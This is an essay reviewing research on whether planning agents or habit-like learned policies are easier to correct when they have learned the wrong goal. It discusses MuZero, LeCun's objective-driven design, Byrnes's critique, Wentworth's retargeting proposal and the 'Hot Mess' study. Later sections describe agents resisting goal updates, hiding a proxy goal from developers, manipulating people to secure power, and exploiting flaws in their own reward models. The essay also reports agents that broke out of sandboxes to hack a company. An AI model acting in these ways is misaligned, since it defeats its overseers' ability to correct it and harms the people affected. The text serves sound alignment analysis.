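Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how model-free agents choose between new objects. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Their main analysis covered 12 agents trained on one object and 96 trained on one object and then another. They put each trained agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible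 pairs of 24 objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with a rule much like the one that chess players use for ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

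If one object scores two points more than another, an agent should choose it about 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted which object agents chose more often in 89.73% of the pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the new goal lacked.

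To explain this, Brown and Young built a model of how preferences develop. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on goal g, the model gives any other object x the value

V(x) = V(g) × (x · g) / (g · g)

Here x · g is the similarity of the two objects. It is the sum of the weights of the features they share, and a feature has a larger weight if the network learns about it more readily. Suppose shape has a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1, and the agent trains on a red cross. The red cross's similarity to itself is 5. A black cross shares only its shape, so it gets 4/5 of the red cross's value, and a red ring shares only its colour, so it gets 1/5.

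If the agent then trains on the black cross, it already has most of the value it needs, so it has little left to learn about black. This helps to explain why an early goal can keep the agent from learning a later one. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well, so order seems to have had a fairly small effect.

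These results suggest that a stored policy can extend a goal coherently to unfamiliar objects. They also support Millidge's expectation that such a policy will stay close to what training rewarded, since the agents preferred objects that resembled their old goals. However, Brown and Young used one training algorithm, one type of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. They did not test whether the agents planned their routes.

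On some problems, a learned policy can match a planner. In *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning*, Patsantzis (2025) used a planner to train a model-free controller. The controller solved every grid-navigation problem that the planner solved, in random mazes and on maps of lakes with wide open areas. But it depended on the planner for training, so a planner still has an advantage when nobody can supply examples of how to handle a new kind of situation.

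### When the world model is wrong

A planner loses that advantage if its world model is inaccurate in the new situation. Richens and colleagues note that accurate models of real-world systems can be extremely difficult to learn, and that a model's errors limit any agent that depends on it.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines the world models learned by MuZero, a successful planner. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the video game Breakout, then compared the rewards that the agents' world models predicted for various ways of acting with the true rewards. Predictions got worse as the behaviour became less like the behaviour that had generated the training data. This limited how much planning could improve on what the agents had already learned.

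MuZero also tends to search among familiar actions. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c P(a | s) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value, and P(a | s) is the probability that the learned policy would choose it. N is the number of times the search has tried any action from this point, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried this one. With c at 1.25 and 49 tries so far, an untried action gets a bonus of 5.25 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.6, but only about 0.09 if the probability is 0.01, so the search may never try an action that the policy rates as unlikely.

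In MuZero, He and colleagues found that this bias helps because it keeps the search where the world model is more accurate. The bias should also make such an agent less likely to find a new route to a proxy goal. They report that an earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), found that MuZero benefits from planning mainly while it learns. Once it was trained, searching before each move usually added little, perhaps because the learned policy was already close to optimal.

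A poor world model is weak protection against a wrong goal, because developers have good reason to improve the model. A better model could also make an agent more competent at pursuing a wrong goal, a risk described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

Some planners can reject bad goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets for themselves and use an estimator to judge whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates make both incompetence and misgeneralised goals less likely. But checking feasibility would not rule out a proxy goal that the agent can achieve, such as reaching the end of a CoinRun level.

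### Failures with no consistent goal

An agent also has to keep working towards its proxy goal to do the kind of harm that Byrnes fears. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how consistently language models fail. They generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The total error is bias squared plus variance, and Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of it "error-incoherence". Suppose a robot is supposed to stop on a mark. If it stops 3 cm to the right on average, with a variance of 1, its error is 9 + 1 = 10 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. If it is only 1 cm off on average but has a variance of 9, the error is still 10 but the error-incoherence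 is 0.9. In the first case, the robot behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong place, and in the second, it is erratic.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on factual questions, programming tasks and questions related to AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The attempts with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were still less consistent. On programming tasks, errors were also less consistent when models took more actions.

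Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones, errors tended to become less consistent as the models got larger, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

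If Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper is right, many long plans for a proxy goal would fail. But the blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a poor measure of danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, even though it hardly ever missed its target. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

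Two shorter critiques question what the measurements mean. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that when questions are sorted by length of reasoning, the results could have other explanations, although the comparison within questions partly answers this. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

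These experiments also reveal little about misgeneralised goals, because the tasks were not designed to separate a proxy goal from the intended one. CoinRun was designed to do this, and its agents failed very consistently, running through the wall every time they reached it. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers train capable models on a badly specified objective.

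### Would cheap computation remove the limit on planning?

Planning takes time and attention, which is one reason animals form habits. By Keramati and colleagues' rule, a rat that earns 0.5 units of reward a second should not spend a second on deliberation that would gain it only 0.1 units. An artificial agent that could do the same calculation in a hundredth of a second would forgo only 0.005 units to gain 0.1, so it should plan. Faster computers could let artificial agents plan in situations where an animal would act from habit.

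More computing power only partly relieves the limits on planning, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with each step ahead. With four actions available at each step, a thousand times more computing power would extend an exhaustive search by only about five steps. Practical planners look further ahead by ignoring unpromising branches, but they usually rely on learned policies and values to choose which. This is one reason Millidge expects future systems to remain mostly amortised. Extra computation also doesn't correct a world model that predicts the wrong result.

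Planning may, however, make an agent more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer improved their accuracy and made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent. Combining ten answers from o4-mini improved consistency more, reducing the variance to about a tenth. An agent often can't undo an action and try again, but it could compare several plans before acting. Combining answers left the bias unchanged, so the same method could make an agent pursue a proxy goal more reliably without correcting the goal.

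A longer search can also run into mistakes in the value function that a shorter one would miss. Suppose the value function wildly overrates one plan in a thousand. A planner that considers ten random plans has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one, while a planner that considers a thousand has about a 63% chance. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it will probably choose an overrated plan if it finds one. An agent that repeats what earned reward in training is less likely to come up with such a plan.

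## Is a wrong goal easier to correct in a planner or in a creature of habit?

A wrong goal is easier to correct in a planner than in a creature of habit, as long as the correction changes the value the planner uses to choose its actions. In the lever-and-chain example, the planner switched to the chain as soon as the pellet lost its value, while the cached learner needed more practice first.

The planner's advantage should grow with the number of actions that serve the same goal. If a rat knows 20 ways to get pellets and pellets become worthless, a rat that plans should stop using all 20, but a simple cached learner would have to learn separately that each one is no longer worthwhile. An agent that runs on a neural network might need less practice, because what it learns about one action can affect others.

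However, a correction can fail to change the value that a planner uses to choose its actions. For example, lowering the reward at a target did not correct DreamerV2, because its world model still predicted a higher reward. The Sokoban networks plan their moves, but nobody has found a part of them that could be edited to change the value of a target.

A planner is therefore easier to correct only if people can access its goal. Yann LeCun wants to make that possible by building the goal as a separate part of the agent, while John Wentworth wants to find the goal inside a network that has already learned one.

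### LeCun's objective-driven agents

LeCun, a deep learning researcher who chairs AMI Labs, wants agents to plan towards an explicit objective. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes giving a system a target state and letting it work out which actions its world model predicts will lead there. He expects people to keep telling such systems what to work on, even if the systems are better at the work.

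In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model is roughly like retraining a habit, while changing an explicit objective is more like devaluing the food. He also thinks foresight itself makes an agent safer, and told an audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

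LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* gives the most detailed version of the design. Byrnes (2023) quotes the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's discomfort as a single number, now or in a future that its world model predicts. The cost might rise near a fire or when the agent wields a dangerous tool, and fall when its battery is full or people nearby seem happy. Another part, the critic, learns to predict later costs. The agent searches for actions that keep its costs low over the long run.

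Suppose the toy robot worked this way. Carrying ten toys to the window takes 2 units of effort, and carrying them to the box by the door takes 4, so it chooses the window. If its developers add a penalty of 1 for every toy left outside the box, the window plan's total rises to 12 and the box plan's stays at 4. The robot should take the toys to the box on its next run, without any practice.

LeCun's paper says that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. It therefore doesn't propose correcting the agent in this way while it is running. Another module can adjust how the costs drive the agent at different times, but safety would depend largely on choosing the right costs beforehand. Developers could presumably install a new cost module in the next version. But the critic would still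 have learned to predict the old costs, and it could mislead the planner until the critic learned the new ones, much as MuZero's stored values did.

LeCun's most recent statements are more general. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from AI agents, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he also called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

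LeCun had applied the same view to real incidents earlier that month. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, the incident gives little evidence about whether agents learn wrong goals. But an agent that does exactly what people asked can still cause harm if its objective doesn't penalize harmful means.

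### Why an explicit objective may not be enough

Byrnes replies that nobody yet knows what to put in the cost module. Some of the drives that LeCun's paper suggests could make an agent harder to control. If the module penalizes a low battery and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, the agent has a reason to manipulate them or to find a way to recharge without permission. Leaving out this form of hunger would not solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has a use for power and resources.

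LeCun's paper suggests other drives to make the agent sociable and kind, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. It gives few details, so Byrnes sketches one way to build them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers then freeze it and put it in the cost module.

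An agent could get excellent ratings from this network by strapping people into beds and giving them drugs until they praised it. Byrnes does not claim the agent would necessarily want to do this, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

The frozen network may misjudge situations unlike those people rated, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike any the agent has tried. A planner that searches for plans that these two rate highly will tend to find these mistakes. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own, and discovers that a strange texture gets a higher rating than any real person could. The comparison with jets is weaker here, because a jet does not search for flaws in its own safety system.

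Freezing the cost module would preserve such a mistake just as it would a good objective. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems. It also recommends studying the architecture, even for people who do not expect it to work, as practice in finding flaws in alignment proposals.

Even if Byrnes is right, developers using LeCun's design would know where the objective is because they put it there, which would help them correct it. They would still have to write an objective that matches what they intend and make sure the critic learns it correctly.

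### Retargeting a learned search

Developers do not write the objective of a mesa-optimizer, so they would first have to find it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing this with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search":

1. Find the network's internal concept of what it ought to pursue, such as what its user intends.
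2. Find the part of the network that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Point that search at the concept, by rewiring it or setting its input.

Retargeting an agent's search would be the closest equivalent to devaluing a rat's food, since the agent would keep its skills and world model and only its goal would change. Wentworth argues that this would completely solve inner alignment, though developers would still have to choose the right target. He expects they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep a half-formed search from becoming dangerous. He wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

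The proposal depends on the network having a usable concept of the new goal and a search that can accept it. Wentworth suggests that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous anyway. But the CoinRun agents pursued a proxy goal competently, and no one has shown that they searched at all.

In the comments on his post, a critic doubts that advanced systems will have a search that is easy to redirect. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and most of the work would be coming up with those ten. If every plan the toy robot generates ends under the window, telling it to pick the one that best fills the toy box would change little.

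Another comment makes a similar point about Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish searches quickly because it has specialised ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximise its number of pawns instead, those shortcuts and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, an agent can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls. He also notes that people readily take on arbitrary tasks at work, which suggests that human brains contain a search that others can redirect. But he concedes that people spend most of their time acting "out of cache". How well retargeting works may therefore depend on how much of an agent's skill is specific to its old goal. A partly habitual agent would need some retraining as well as retargeting.

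Finding the right concept could also be difficult. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even if a network has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy. A correction that points a planner's search at a fuzzy concept could replace one proxy goal with another.

### An attempt to find and change an agent's goal

*Searching for Goals* tested the idea on a small agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent had about 5 million weights and had trained for 1 billion steps with a model-free method.

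The researchers first tried to decode the agent's current goal from its internal activity. Their classifiers were accurate, but so were classifiers given only what the agent could observe in the game. The agent's surroundings and possessions often made the best next action obvious, so the classifiers' accuracy was not evidence of an internal goal. Steering the agent with the decoded patterns did not make it pursue other goals.

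A second method worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough for it to match the fine-tuned copy's performance on the new goal.

*Searching for Goals* interprets the result as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes" rather than long-term planning. Different goals seemed to depend on different sets of weights, and the researchers found no shared set that they could redirect toward any goal. They think retargeting might be easier in agents based on language models, which may already have learned about most goals people would want to give them.

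The experiment covered only one agent in one game, but it shows that an agent can be hard to retarget and still be fairly quick to retrain, since fine-tuning took only a twentieth as many steps as the original training. The researchers could retrain it because they knew which reward they wanted and had a simulator for the agent to practise in. *Searching for Goals* also cites Mini and colleagues (2023), who did alter a maze-solving agent's behaviour by changing an internal representation. Some learned goals are therefore easier to change in this way than others.

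### When a planner expects the correction

An experimenter can feed a rat until it is full without worrying that it will try to protect its interest in pellets. A capable planner, however, might try to protect its goals. Byrnes lists preventing others from changing one's desires as one of the things that are useful for almost any goal.

Suppose the toy robot gains 10 units of value for each day it piles toys under the window, and it predicts that its owners will update its goal tomorrow. If it lets them, it expects 10 units from today and nothing after that. If it can prevent the update for 30 days, it expects 300. It evaluates both futures by its current goal, so how satisfied it would be with the new one doesn't count. For much the same reason, most parents would refuse a pill that made them happily indifferent to their children.

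To act on this incentive, an agent needs a world model that includes the update, plans that extend past it, and a way to interfere with it. An agent that plans only a few seconds ahead wouldn't see a reason to resist. One that plans further ahead could hide its proxy goal instead of openly resisting, so that its developers never try to correct it.

An agent with only a cached policy might interfere with retraining if earlier training happened to reward similar behavior, such as moving away from people who reach for its controls. A planner could interfere without that history, so the planning ability that makes it dangerous in new situations may also make it harder to correct.

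### What satiety does for an animal

Animals pursue many goals only up to a limit, which artificial agents often lack. Each pellet a hungry rat eats makes the next one less attractive, so the rat eventually stops working for food without anyone having to monitor or stop it.

A reward function does this only if its designers make it. If a robot gets 1 unit for every toy it moves, the thousandth toy is worth as much as the first. A discount factor makes later rewards worth less, but by the same amount however many toys the robot has already moved. The designers could instead make each toy worth half as much as the one before. The total would then stay below 2 units, and after ten toys the robot would have less than 0.002 left to gain, so even a small penalty for effort should make it stop.

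One of the drives suggested in LeCun's paper is a form of satiety, because it makes the agent comfortable when its energy supply is full. This limits how much the agent consumes at one time, but a planner can predict that it will run low again and keep pursuing energy, like the agent in Byrnes's example that tries to secure its own electricity. People who are full still buy food for next week. Similarly, a robot that gains almost nothing from an eleventh toy could still put a lot of effort into guarding the first ten.

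Satiety also limits only the goal that has been satisfied. A full rat may go looking for water, and a robot with a full battery may keep piling up toys. An artificial agent would need a limit on its proxy goal, but its designers do not know it has one. They could set a general limit on its time, energy or number of actions, but they would have to enforce it from outside.

### Learning from the result

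Animals also update what an outcome is worth by experiencing it, as rats do when they taste a food again in a new bodily state. The nearest equivalent in an artificial agent is a reward signal that keeps training its value function or critic. If the toy robot were still learning and received no reward for a pile under the window, it could learn that its goal was mistaken.

This works only if the reward measures what the designers intended. A sick rat's body responds to the food regardless of what the rat expected, but a robot's reward might come from a camera that counts only how many toys have left the middle of the floor. The robot would then keep earning full reward for piling them under the window. In Byrnes's example of the drugged patients, the agent's experience would also confirm that its plan was working.

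Many agents also stop learning before release, so even an accurate signal would change nothing until their developers retrained them. Agents that keep learning may still retain the old value, as DreamerV2 did. A language-model agent can receive a correction in words without a change to its weights, but a model that has learned to ignore changes in its task may not act on the correction.

An animal's body both weakens its pursuit of a goal and provides evidence about what the goal is worth. An artificial agent has no such process unless someone builds one, and people usually have to do part of this work by monitoring the agent and deciding when to correct it. How easily a rat gives up a worthless pellet is therefore a poor guide to how easily an artificial planner would give up a proxy goal.

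### How likely must the correction be to work?

A planner may be easier to correct, but it can also do more harm because it can reach its goal in more new situations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner and an agent with a cached policy have the same proxy goal, and each does one unit of harm every time it reaches that goal. In 100 new situations, the planner would reach it 95 times and the other agent 20 times.

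Before the agents enter these situations, their developers attempt a correction. It reaches the planner's goal with probability q, in which case the planner does no harm. It leaves the cached policy unchanged. On average, the planner then does 95(1 − q) units of harm and the cached policy does 20. The planner does less harm if

95(1 − q) < 20

which means that q must be greater than 1 − 20/95, or about 0.79. A correction that works three times out of four would not be reliable enough.

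The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If retraining corrects the cached policy with probability p, the policy's average harm falls to 20(1 − p), and q must exceed 1 − (20/95)(1 − p). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Planner does less harm if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| The cached policy reaches the proxy goal 60 times | 0.37 |
| The cached policy reaches the proxy goal 90 times | 0.05 |
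| The planner does twice as much harm each time | 0.89 |
| The planner's correction takes effect only after 10 situations | 0.88 |
| Retraining corrects the cached policy half the time | 0.89 |
| Retraining corrects the cached policy nine times in ten | 0.98 |

Which of the two is safer depends mostly on how competent the cached policy is in new situations. If those situations are much like the ones in training, as the CoinRun levels were, the policy may do almost as much harm as the planner, so even an unreliable way to correct the planner could make it the safer of the two. If the situations are so unfamiliar that the policy usually fails, the planner is safer only if it can be corrected very reliably.

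Retraining favours the cached policy, but it takes time. If it always works but takes effect only after 50 of the 100 situations, the policy will already have done about 10 units of harm, the same average as if retraining worked immediately but only half the time. Delay is worse for the planner, which does 0.95 units of harm per situation. If correcting it takes 22 situations, it will already have done more harm than an uncorrected policy would do in all 100, so no value of q would be high enough.

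If the planner resists correction, q falls. Suppose a correction would reach the planner's goal 90% of the time without resistance, but the planner blocks one in five of the corrections that would have succeeded. Then q is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the cached policy does less harm on average.

The worst case can also be much worse than the average. With q at 0.8, the planner does an average of 19 units of harm, slightly less than the cached policy's 20. But it does no harm four times out of five and 95 units the rest of the time. For misplaced toys, the average is a reasonable guide. If harm above, say, 50 units could not be undone, the cached policy would be safer.
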